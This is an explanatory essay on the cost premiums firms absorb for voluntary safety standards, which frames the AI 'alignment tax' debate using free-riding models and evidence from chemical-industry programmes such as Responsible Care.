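# How large a cost premium firms have absorbed for voluntary safety standards

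## What counts as a cost premium, and the claim to be tested

A voluntary standard is a rule or pledge that no law obliges a firm to adopt. Industry bodies, governments and campaign groups write these standards, and a firm can also set its own. For example, food companies promise to buy only cage-free eggs, manufacturers join programmes to cut their pollution, and software makers add security defences that slow their programs down. Meeting most of these standards costs a firm more than not meeting them, and the difference is the cost premium.

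How large a cost premium firms will accept voluntarily has become a practical question in artificial intelligence, because many precautions a developer could take against misuse of its systems, or against losing control of them, go beyond what the law requires. Researchers use the term alignment tax, or safety tax, for the extra cost, lost performance or delay of making an AI system safe, compared with an equally capable system without the safety work. Many of them expect developers to accept this tax only if it is small. The most specific version of this expectation, the small-overhead threshold, is that firms voluntarily adopt a safety measure when its cost is below some small fixed percentage and refuse it above that. Other industries have had decades to confirm or refute this claim, compared with only a few years for AI developers.

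### Where the threshold comes from

No one person came up with the threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2017 that aligning an advanced AI would add significantly to development time. In a 2020 talk, according to the reference entry *Alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano divided the possible responses into getting developers to pay the tax and finding methods that reduce it. Neither response requires a threshold.

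*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, states that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." InstructGPT was a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human ratings to do what users asked. The extra training lowered its scores on several public benchmarks, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) repeats the expectation and counts the tax as the method's complexity plus the loss of general capability. Neither paper gives a figure for a "high" tax.

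Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the costs of aligning a model into three kinds. Leike led the safety team at OpenAI when he wrote it, and he used InstructGPT and the first ChatGPT as examples. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned version. A development tax is what the alignment work costs in researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to make a freshly trained model aligned enough to release.

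To express a performance tax in money, Leike asks how much more computing the safer model needs, each time someone uses it, to match the unaligned model's score. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. For example, if the safer model can match that score only by writing two answers to every request and keeping the better one, computing doubles and the tax is 100%. In his second example, the model writes four answers on 10% of tasks, and he gives the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%. A reader pointed out the error. The other 90% of tasks still need as much computing as before, so the total is 4 × 10% + 90% = 130% of the original and the tax is 30%. In general, running a model *k* times on a share *p* of its tasks gives a tax of *p* × (*k* − 1).

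Then comes the remark that gives the threshold a figure. Where several companies sell similar models, Leike wrote, "even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive", because a seller who charges 10% more than its rivals could lose a lot of customers in the long run. Software developers who rent access to a model can switch to another with little trouble, which makes such products especially sensitive. His one market example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He adds himself that the products differed in other ways too. So the 10% is an informed guess about how customers behave, from someone well placed to make one, and no measurement stands behind it. (Security engineers quote similar limits, of 5% and 10%, for defences that slow software down.)

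The same essay gives reasons to doubt that one percentage could fit every case. Some alignment work has a negative tax. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, because the larger model had not been trained to help them. And when a company uses AI internally to do alignment research, no customer is comparing prices, so Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable. On his account, the tax developers will tolerate depends on who bears it and whether they can switch to a competitor.

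### Safety budgets and proposed spending shares

In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes the limit as a budget. In his model, an AI developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can invent measures that sacrifice less usefulness or get the developer to enlarge the budget.

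A limit on added costs could be a threshold for each measure or a budget for all of them, and the two lead to different predictions. Suppose a developer has a limit of 10% and is considering three measures that each add 4% to costs. If the limit applies to each measure separately, the developer adopts all three and pays 12% more. If it is a budget, the developer can adopt only two. A developer could also raise a budget for an expensive but very effective measure that a fixed threshold would rule out.

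Shlegeris says his model fits a developer who shares the safety advocate's beliefs but is in a hurry, or one who concedes to concerned staff up to some cost. It fits badly when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or employees with other priorities. The company then adopts whatever satisfies those people with the least inconvenience, and a measure's safety value may have little to do with whether it is adopted. Cost still matters in such cases, but Redwood Research's post suggests that it may account for less than half of a measure's political feasibility. How easily outsiders can understand or verify the measure may matter more. If so, a simple cost threshold will not reliably predict what firms do, because they will sometimes refuse cheap, useful measures and pay for expensive, visible ones.

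Several people have estimated the budget, but their figures mean different things. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagines a company that cares little about misaligned AI but employs ten people who care a lot, and he sometimes gives them 3% of the company's computing. That figure is a guess about what a reluctant firm would tolerate. One commenter started from headcount, ten researchers in about a thousand, and got 1%. Another lowered this to 0.3%, arguing that the company would value the ten researchers' work less than its other research.

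In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) call on major technology companies and public funders to give at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. This is far more than Shlegeris's 3%, though the figures are not exactly comparable because the 3% is a share of computing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from a forecasting group, would have the law require a minimum share of computing for published safety research, starting at perhaps 5% and rising to perhaps 25%, with another 70% reserved for outside customers. Supporters of a legal minimum doubt that firms would do enough voluntarily, but their proposal does not show how much firms would do.

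Others measure the limit in time. *What's the short timeline plan?* discusses what safety plan to offer a laboratory that will accept a delay of at most three months. Shlegeris's collaborator Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, considers a company that spends its lead of two to nine months over its rivals on safety work.

How much safety work a system needs is a separate question from how much its developer will pay for. *Safety tax functions* plots how the required investment changes as AI systems become more capable, with one curve for each level of risk people are willing to accept. A developer with a fixed 5% safety budget could therefore spend enough on one generation of models and far too little on the next.

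### The base of a percentage

A cost premium given as a percentage means little without its base, the amount it is a percentage of. For example, a hypothetical electric kettle sells for $100 and costs its maker $95 to produce and sell, leaving a profit of $5. One of its parts is a $5 switch that cuts the power when the kettle boils dry. To meet a voluntary standard, the maker would have to use a more reliable switch that costs $6.

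| Base | Amount | The extra $1 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| The switch | $5 | 20% |
| Total cost of the kettle | $95 | about 1.05% |
| Price | $100 | 1% |
| Profit | $5 | 20% |

All four percentages are correct, but a campaigner for the standard will cite 1% of the price, while the maker's finance director will cite a fifth of the profit. A threshold of, say, 5% would imply adoption on two of these bases and refusal on the other two, so anyone proposing a threshold must name its base before the claim can be tested. Whether a firm can absorb a premium also depends on its margin. A premium of 10% of the price would be $10 on the kettle, twice the profit, and the maker could not survive it without charging more. A firm that keeps $60 of every $100 in sales could pay the same $10 and remain very profitable.

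InstructGPT shows the same effect with real figures. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the main alignment training run took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. The alignment run therefore took about 1.6% as much computing work. Leike's rough estimate for the same project is higher, at 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost, because he also counts the software, the human raters and the researchers' effort. Whether InstructGPT passes a 3% test depends on which figure is used.

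A large percentage of a small cost can be just as misleading. If AI systems do alignment research that would cost 1% of a new model's development budget, and safety precautions make it eleven times as expensive, the tax on the research is 1,000%, but Leike calculates that the research still costs only 11% of the budget. He adds that the tax must not grow much from one generation of models to the next, or it will compound. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* applies similar arithmetic to everyday use. If a treatment that multiplies costs by 100 applies to only 0.1% of actions, it adds 0.1% × 99, or just under 10%, to the overall cost. The usual objection to expensive safety measures, that a rival who skips them will undercut the lab that pays, assumes that the tax falls on every action an AI takes. Concentrating the tax depends on identifying dangerous actions in advance, which, according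 to the post, may be impossible if risk is spread widely across tasks.

A share of computing also depends on what it is measured against. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing it had secured to date to superintelligence alignment, over four years. Because that base was fixed, the pledge became a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing with each new purchase of chips. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* thought that 3% of a leading company's current computing would probably exceed that 20%. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that uses 50% of its computing to make its systems more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety. Doubling the safety share would take another 5% of all computing, which is 10% of the capability research share or 11% of the customer share, depending on which is cut.

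Some premiums are not measured in money. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which presents a method for training AI models that reason at length before they answer, defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. This measure is sensible for comparing training methods. Comparing it with the price of a kettle switch would require a conversion like Leike's, from lost performance to the extra computing that restores it.

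### Who pays, how often, and in what form

The maker of the kettle need not bear the whole dollar. The gross premium is the full extra cost, here $1. Pass-through is the share of it that the firm recovers by charging customers more. What remains after price rises, savings and subsidies comes out of the firm's own profit, and this is the absorbed premium:

absorbed premium = gross premium − price rise − savings − subsidies

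If the maker raises the price by 60 cents and the better switch saves 10 cents per kettle in warranty claims, pass-through is 60% and the absorbed premium is 30 cents, or 6% of the profit. The customer pays most of the cost, even though the company will describe the standard as its own commitment.

Raising the price risks losing some buyers. Say the maker sells 1,000 kettles, and all its costs vary with the number sold. If it absorbs the full dollar and keeps every buyer, its profit falls from $5,000 to $4,000. If it passes the full dollar on, it still earns $5 on each kettle, so it makes more than by absorbing if it keeps more than 800 buyers. Few buyers have a reason to leave if every competitor adopts the same switch, but if none does, Leike's worry about the seller who charges 10% more applies to kettles too. Pass-through is also possible in AI. In the model of *Market Incentives for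 AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI system bear costs when it behaves unsafely, so they will pay higher access fees for a safer one, and the provider recovers some of its safety spending. The result is theoretical and covers only harms that fall on the paying customer.

A one-off cost adds less to each unit as the firm sells more units. If redesigning the kettle to take the new switch costs $100,000 and the firm sells 50,000 kettles a year, the redesign adds $2 to each kettle over one year's sales, or 20 cents over ten years'. The more expensive switch is a recurring cost, which adds $1 to every kettle for as long as the firm makes them, or $500,000 over the same ten years. A firm that quits the standard cannot recover the money it spent on the redesign, but it can stop paying the extra dollar at any time. Recurring premiums are therefore the better test of whether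 firms keep their promises. Leike believed that most of InstructGPT's development cost was one-off and would have been about the same for a model ten times larger, which would make it a tenth as large in percentage terms. He also expected companies to spend more on aligning their more expensive models, which would raise the percentage.

Delay is a third kind of cost, and it is hard to convert into the other two. If a kettle reaches the shops three months late and the buyers go to a rival, its maker loses the profit on 12,500 sales, or $62,500, which is more than the more expensive switch costs in its first year. If the buyers wait, the maker gets its money later. AI developers face the same uncertainty with more at stake, since a few months can decide who has the best model. According to Leike, OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3, but by the time he wrote, it could do similar work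 in three by reusing data and code. He warned that future models would need new methods and that the time saved might not last.

The delay caused by safety spending also depends on where the computing comes from. In Gan's model, taking it from customers causes no delay, but they get less service. Taking it from capability research slows progress, though by less than the cut. Under the model's main assumption, halving the computing for research leaves its pace at 71% of what it was. A single percentage doesn't show whether a particular company would rather annoy its customers or fall behind its rivals.

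### Why the record is biased

Even with these definitions, good figures are hard to find. A firm rarely publishes what a voluntary standard costs it, because competitors could use the figure to estimate its margins and customers could use it to judge how far the firm could cut prices. The firms that do publish may be those whose costs turned out to be low. On AI, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, found theoretical reasons to expect developers to underinvest in safety, but said empirical evidence was scarce. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), again warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may put themselves at a disadvantage. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work in the long run is still limited.

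Many of the existing estimates come from people with a stake in them. An industry body that opposes a standard tends to estimate high, since a high figure may stop the proposal. It also usually has to estimate before anyone has tried to meet the standard cheaply. Campaigners have the opposite incentive, and they can often make the cost look small by expressing it as a share of a large base. An estimate made before adoption and an audited cost from afterwards are different kinds of evidence, even when both are called "the cost of compliance".

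The hardest bias to correct is that a measure every firm judged too expensive to try leaves no invoices, price changes or record of firms abandoning it. The measures that do leave data are the ones someone expected to be affordable, so a survey of voluntary standards will find mostly small premiums whether or not a threshold exists. If firms had adopted a hundred measures with premiums under 3%, that would be equally consistent with a strict limit of 3% and with a willingness to pay 15% if asked. Distinguishing these possibilities requires cases where the premium was large, or rose after firms had committed, and where someone recorded which firms kept paying.

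## When paying for a voluntary standard is profitable, and when free-riding begins

A firm that pays for a voluntary standard usually gets something back. Customers may pay more for the product, and the new process may save energy or materials. Safer products bring fewer lawsuits, and a cleaner industry gives legislators less reason to write a law. The firm may escape a sanction, such as a boycott or expulsion from its trade association. If its conduct improves the reputation of the whole industry, it also enjoys its own share of that improvement. A firm that cares only about profit keeps paying as long as

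cost premium ≤ customer premium + savings + liability and regulation avoided + sanction escaped + own share of the industry's benefit

All the amounts need to be on the same base, such as a percentage of revenue, and each includes only the difference this firm's own decision makes. If a law would pass or fail regardless of what the firm does, it adds nothing to the right-hand side, however expensive it would be.

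A profit-seeking firm's reasons to absorb costs that customer payments and savings don't cover are the laws, lawsuits and sanctions it avoids and its share of the industry's benefit. Owners who care about safety for its own sake may pay more than these benefits are worth, but the condition can't be used to estimate how much more.

### Ten firms and a cost of 2%

Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, each with revenue of 100 a year. A safety standard costs each adopter 2. Each adopter also brings every firm in the industry, itself included, a benefit of 0.5, because accidents become rarer and buyers trust the product more. If all ten adopt, each firm receives 5, pays 2 and nets 3. A firm that then leaves still receives 4.5 from the other nine and pays nothing, so it gains 1.5 by leaving. The other nine have the same incentive, and if all ten leave, each firm's net benefit falls from 3 to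 0.

Free-riding begins here when the standard costs more than 0.5% of revenue. Below that, a firm would adopt the standard even if no other firm did. Above 5%, the standard would not be worth its cost even if all ten firms adopted it. Between 0.5% and 5%, the firms are better off if all of them pay than if none do, but each would gain more by being the only one to stop. Even a premium of 0.6% of revenue is therefore in the range where firms free-ride.

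Free-riding also depends on the number of firms. If the ten merged into two companies with revenue of 500 each, a company's own adoption of the standard would cost it 10 and bring it 12.5, so adopting would be profitable without further inducement. The cost at which free-riding begins would rise from 0.5% to 2.5% of revenue.

If there are again ten firms and customers pay each adopter 1.6 extra, a firm gets 4.6 by staying and 4.5 by leaving, so it stays by a margin of only 0.1. Customers cover four-fifths of the cost, so the absorbed premium is 0.4.

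Suppose again that customers pay nothing extra, but that a single exit would trigger a law costing each firm 6. If the other nine firms stay, a firm that leaves receives 4.5 and pays 6, for a net of −1.5, compared with 3 if it stays. Such a firm is pivotal, meaning that its decision alone determines whether the law comes. It would bear a cost of up to 6.5 to stay, thirteen times the 0.5 it would bear if its exit did not affect whether the law came.

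| What the firm gains by staying | Highest cost it will bear, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Its own share of the industry's benefit | 0.5% |
| That share and a customer premium of 1.6 | 2.1% |
| That share and an avoided law costing 6 | 6.5% |
| All three | 8.1% |

A one-in-four chance that the firm's exit would trigger the law is enough to justify paying 2, because 0.5 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.

A standard also costs a firm more if customers leave when it raises its price. Say a firm sells 100 units at a price of 1 and makes a profit of 8. The standard adds 0.02 to the cost of each unit, and the firm raises its price by 2% to recover it. If each 1% increase drives away 5% of sales, the firm sells 90 units and earns 7.2, which is better than the 6 it would earn by absorbing the cost. If each 1% drives away 15%, it sells 70 units and earns 5.6, so it would earn more by absorbing the cost or dropping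 the standard. (Both rates are made up for illustration.) As with the kettles, fewer customers leave if every firm raises its price together, so a firm that adopts a standard first and alone may lose a large part of its business, even if the same standard would cost the industry little when every firm adopts it at once.

### Paying to keep a law away

Avoiding a law makes the biggest difference in the table, and *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) bases a theory of voluntary standards on this effect. In the model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and they cannot reverse the choice. Consumers then see the result and decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter law, with the firms lobbying against them. Finally, the firms produce and compete as usual. The model assumes that the firms are identical and that a voluntary cut costs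 exactly as much as the same cut under a law.

Even if the costs are equal, firms volunteer because lobbying is expensive for consumers. In a simplified version of the model, a law is worth 10 to consumers and campaigning for it costs them 4, so they will settle for a voluntary cut worth 6. The firms make a smaller cut than the law would have required, and they save the money they would have spent fighting it.

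How much firms volunteer depends on how hard it is for the public to organise a campaign for legislation. If organising is so hard that no campaign will ever come, firms do nothing. As it gets easier, they have to offer more to prevent a campaign. If it becomes very easy, preventing a campaign may cost more than fighting it, and voluntary effort can drop back to zero. A fixed percentage threshold therefore cannot predict what firms will pay. Firms with nothing to fear from legislators would refuse a measure costing 0.1% of revenue, but might pay several percent once a campaign became likely.

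Firms can also free-ride on efforts to forestall a law, since each would like the others to make the cuts. Maxwell and colleagues find that firms acting separately can still hold off a law if the necessary cut is small, because each sees that the effort would fail without its own contribution. Larger cuts are possible only if the firms coordinate. Maxwell and colleagues cite earlier research that found more voluntary pollution cuts in industries with many competitors, although free-riding might be expected to make them rarer there, as in the merger example above. They suggest that the number of firms also changes how strict a law the industry faces, and that this effect may outweigh free-riding.

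They tested the theory on American factories' releases of seventeen toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required it. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. This fits the theory, but membership is a rough proxy, because a state with many environmentalists probably also has more demanding customers, employees and neighbours. The data include no costs, so they do not show how large a premium the threat led firms to pay.

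*Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) examines metal-finishing shops. Emissions fell more where the threat of regulation was greater, both among shops that had joined a voluntary programme and among those that had not. Joining had no robust effect of its own. The threat seems to have mattered more than the programme, though the theory does not easily explain why outsiders also cut their emissions when they could have left the job to others.

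In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes and measured how much regulation each group still wanted. Fairly modest programmes reduced the demand in all three groups, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. In an industry of ten firms, almost any firm could therefore raise the demand for regulation again by leaving, whereas a small firm in an industry of thousands could leave without any effect and would have little reason to stay.

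The theory would be weakened if firms kept spending just as much after the threat of a law had clearly disappeared, and neither customers nor sanctions explained the spending. Equally high spending in industries that legislators had never threatened would also count against it.

### Why some firms pay while others don't

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, start from a similar threat and ask which firms pay. A regulator sets a pollution target for a whole industry and threatens to tax emissions if the industry misses it, but doesn't care which firms make the cuts.

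The simplest example has two identical firms. Each earns 100 − (10 − *e*)², where *e* is its emissions, so each would choose to emit 10 units and earn 100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 to 16. If the firms miss that target, the regulator will impose a tax of 4 per unit, which will make each firm cut to 8.

| Who cuts voluntarily | Emissions of the two firms | Profits of the two firms |
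|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 and 8 | 96 and 96 |
| One | 6 and 10 | 84 and 100 |
| Neither, so both pay the tax | 8 and 8 | 64 and 64 |

If both firms cut, either one can stop, let the other make up the difference and raise its profit from 96 to 100. The remaining firm then gives up 16 instead of 4, because each further unit is more expensive to cut. It keeps paying because it still earns 84, whereas if it stopped too, the tax would be imposed and it would earn only 64. In the stable outcome, one firm bears a premium of 16% of its original profit while an identical competitor bears nothing.

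Dawson and Segerson show that, with more firms, there is a smallest group for which meeting the target is still better than paying the tax, and that only a group of exactly that size is stable. Any member can leave a larger group and the rest will still find it worth continuing. Nobody leaves the smallest group, because one departure would make the arrangement unprofitable for those who remain, they would give up, and everyone would pay the tax.

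Suppose the ten identical firms in the industry must together spend the equivalent of 20% of one firm's revenue to prevent the law, which would cost each firm 6% of its revenue, and that the firms who pay split the bill equally. If five firms paid, each would spend 4%, but one could stop and the other four would still pay, at 5% each. If one of those four stopped, the remaining three would each owe 6.67%, more than the law would cost them, so they would stop too. The stable number of payers is therefore four. Each spends 5% of its revenue while the other six firms spend nothing, so the industry average is 2%.

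This result is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold, under which identical firms facing the same cost would all pay or all refuse. A researcher could conclude that firms do or don't tolerate a 5% premium, depending on whether the study covered the four firms that paid or the six that didn't.

It is also possible in this example that no firm pays, because a firm acting alone would have to spend 20 to save itself 6. Dawson and Segerson think firms might be expected to avoid this outcome, since it leaves some of them worse off than under the voluntary agreement and none better off. But someone still has to bring the four firms together, and each of them would prefer to be among the six that don't pay.

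The model depends on a precise and credible threat. Real firms rarely know exactly how much effort will satisfy a regulator, and they may pay extra to be safe or give up too early. The model also assumes that pollution control is such a small part of total costs that cutting pollution has little effect on prices, which limits its usefulness for studying very large premiums. Because it treats all firms as identical, it cannot predict which ones will pay. Dawson and Segerson cite a European Environment Agency survey that found small and medium-sized firms did much of the free-riding in agreements run by trade associations. That suggests larger firms carry more of the cost, perhaps because the regulator would notice if they stopped.

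It would count against this theory if many more firms than the critical number kept paying for years without any sanction or private reward, or if a member left a group of the minimum size and the others kept paying. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues raise a different difficulty. If a voluntary programme stops people from demanding a law only when nearly every firm joins, the critical number is close to the whole industry and there is little room for free-riders.

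### Standards as clubs

Any firm in the industry can enjoy the benefit discussed so far. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, argue that the most effective voluntary standards also offer a benefit only to members. Economists call this a club good. Many people can share it without using it up, but those who don't pay can be kept out, as at an uncrowded golf course. For a voluntary standard, the club good is the reputation of its label. The theory assumes that some customers, investors and regulators would like to reward responsible firms but cannot tell which ones they are. They can identify these firms by a label they trust, but usually not by a firm's own promises.

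van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, turn the idea into a formula. Making a product to a standard of strictness *θ* adds *αθ* to its unit cost, and each of the club's *n* members pays a fee *c*(*n*) for promotion and inspections. If customers pay a premium *p* for the labelled product, a firm joins when

*p* ≥ *αθ* + *c*(*n*)

The fee falls at first as more firms share the fixed costs, then rises as the club becomes harder to manage. Without a credible label, *p* is zero and nobody makes the greener product. In this version of the theory, firms absorb nothing because customers pay the whole premium, up to what they think the label is worth. If every firm joins the club, membership no longer distinguishes any of them. Stricter rules can make a label more valuable, but they also cost more, so fewer firms join.

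A members-only reward lets firms free-ride in a new way, by keeping the label and skipping the work. In the ten-firm industry with a customer premium of 1.6, an honest member nets 4.6. A member that secretly stops complying still collects the 1.6, plus 4.5 from the others' efforts, and nets 6.1. If the only penalty is losing that year's customer premium, the club must catch cheats about 94% of the time to make cheating unprofitable. With an added fine of 3, it needs to catch only about a third of them. Potoski and Prakash therefore strongly emphasize outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions, which they call "swords." Prospective members also worry that the sponsor will tighten the rules after they have spent money they cannot recover.

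In 2005 the same two researchers, Potoski and Prakash, tested the theory on ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its environmental impact. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* compared 151 certified American facilities with more than 3,500 uncertified ones, adjusting for the fact that facilities choose whether to join. It estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent in violation of clean-air rules by about 8 percentage points, when the average facility was in violation 11% of the time. Setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and over $100,000 per facility. The paper doesn't give this cost as a share of revenue, which could be large for a small workshop and trivial for a car plant.

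The study shows that members improved, but it offers less evidence about why they joined. The evidence that reputation was the reward came from other literature and from interviews with nine regulators and three plant managers. The regulators thought well of the standard, but only one manager described certification as a signal to consumers.

The evidence for a reward from regulators is better. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found that firms that joined a US government programme to cut toxic releases faced less scrutiny afterwards. According to Potoski and Prakash's summary, inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for non-participants. Because only participants received this benefit, it could keep a firm paying even if the public would not notice its exit.

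Under club theory, some members should accept a much larger premium than others, depending on how much their customers or regulators value the label. A fixed threshold would appear to hold only if those rewards were similar everywhere. The theory fails for a standard if its members pay a real cost and get no benefit that outsiders don't also get.

The American chemical industry seems to be such a case. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how an accident at one company affected the share prices of others in the industry. Before 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, a typical accident cost the other companies about 0.3% of their value. After Bhopal, the loss rose to about 1.1%. It became negligible once the industry had set up its safety programme, Responsible Care. Other companies were protected if the one that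 had the accident was a member of the programme, whether or not they were members themselves.

Some firms kept paying for a benefit they could have had for free. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data from the chemical industry to test whether members stayed because they received something that outsiders didn't or because they wanted to keep alive an arrangement that helped the whole industry. The data fitted the second explanation, which makes sense for a profit-seeking firm only if it thinks the arrangement might collapse if it left.

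## Pollution programmes that firms could join without paying

Unless membership in Responsible Care cost chemical companies something, their loyalty to it is not evidence that firms will absorb a cost for the good of their industry. A firm that signs a standard without making the costly changes it asks for, which is called nominal adoption, pays little more than the membership fee. Several large pollution programmes of the 1980s and 1990s did not require an outsider to check whether members had made the changes. But American factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could later compare members with non-members.

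### What Responsible Care asked of its members

In the early 1980s, Dow Canada surveyed public opinion around its chemical plants. People who lived within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while people further away judged it by the reputation of the whole industry. In *Responsible Care*, Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) trace the programme of that name to this finding, which persuaded Dow and several competitors that one company's good behaviour would not restore public trust. Canada's chemical trade association had written a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. In 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster, it made signing the statement a condition of membership, and it later added detailed codes of practice.

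The American association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the programme in 1988 or 1989 (accounts differ). King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. American members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures and specialists but let each company decide how much pollution to cut. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices.

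Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The association's official policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". From 1996 members could volunteer for a review by their peers. More than 60% took part, but the reviewers looked at management systems and did not measure emissions.

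The fee for all this was tiny. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Fee Schedule and Definition of Chemical Sales* for 1995/96 sets annual dues as a percentage of chemical sales, with a minimum of $7,900 and a maximum of $781,100, and adds a compulsory levy of 0.0105% for public outreach. For companies of different sizes, the two charges come to:

| Annual chemical sales | Dues and outreach levy | Share of chemical sales |
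|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $8,425 | 0.17% |
| $75 million | $34,575 | 0.05% |
| $1 billion | $396,000 | 0.04% |
| $10 billion | $1,063,000 | 0.01% |

Even these percentages overstate the price of Responsible Care, because the dues also paid for lobbying and the association's other work. A company that took the codes seriously spent more on carrying them out than on dues. Moffet and colleagues list staff training, written procedures, reporting systems, changes to production processes and consultations with neighbours. Some of that spending earned a return. von Knebel, in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, quotes a report that some insurance brokers gave discounts of up to 30% on cover for environmental damage, depending on how fully a company had implemented the programme. But a company that did none of the work could still keep its membership for a few hundredths of a percent of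 sales.

### Whether members cut their pollution

King and Lenox checked what members did by using the Toxic Release Inventory, the public register in which American factories report their emissions. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

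The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than other companies in the same sectors. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. However, members may have differed from non-members in unmeasured ways, such as reporting their emissions more carefully. When King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between firms and between plants, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant.

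That correction also discards most of the evidence, because it uses only companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore weak evidence that membership slowed improvement, though it is better evidence that membership did not speed it up. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress became faster after 1990, but mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards companies outside it, in which case non-members bore some of the cost.

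Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt more thoroughly with the problem that dirtier companies join. Their method uses the fact that a company enters the programme with all its plants at once. For example, if local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper because Dow has to do that work anyway. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If plants that became members for such reasons then pollute less than similar plants outside the programme, membership is the likely cause. For companies with a single plant, they used other predictors of membership, including whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

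They applied this to 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership did not reduce toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so any average benefit was probably very small. In several of the periods they estimated separately, members' pollution intensity was 7–9% higher than that of comparable non-members. An increase of that size would cancel about a year's progress for the typical plant, which was reducing its pollution intensity by 6% a year. These increases met only a lenient test of statistical significance, so they are less certain than the finding of no average reduction. About 1% of the members' observations showed a significant reduction that could be credited to the programme.

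The method assumes that cleaning up a plant in New Jersey does not make it cheaper for the same company to clean up one in Louisiana, which is doubtful if its engineers share what they learn. Pollution per employee can also rise because a plant automates, although Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction with other measures either. If non-members cleaned up because of the programme, as King and Lenox suspected, comparing the two groups would understate its benefits. But none of these weaknesses makes it likely that typical members spent heavily to cut pollution more than other chemical companies did.

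For accidents, by contrast, the same two researchers estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) that membership prevented about three a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller figure of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that reduction would avoid $180 million a year in losses, about five times what the association expected to collect in dues and outreach levies in 1995/96.

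Companies may have given priority to preventing accidents because Bhopal was the reason for the programme. They also had a stronger financial motive to prevent accidents than to cut legal emissions, since an explosion destroys the owner's equipment and stops production, while legal emissions mostly harm people who live nearby. If members acted only where it repaid the expense, the improvement in accidents is little evidence that they absorbed a cost premium.

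### What outside audits changed

By 2002 the association had renamed itself the American Chemistry Council and decided to require audits. Debra Phillips, who managed the programme there, explained in a 2006 article that performance had levelled off in some areas and people outside the industry wanted independent oversight. According to Phillips, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did in 2002. The voluntary part of the cost had therefore probably shrunk, since a company that left would still have to do most of the same things by law.

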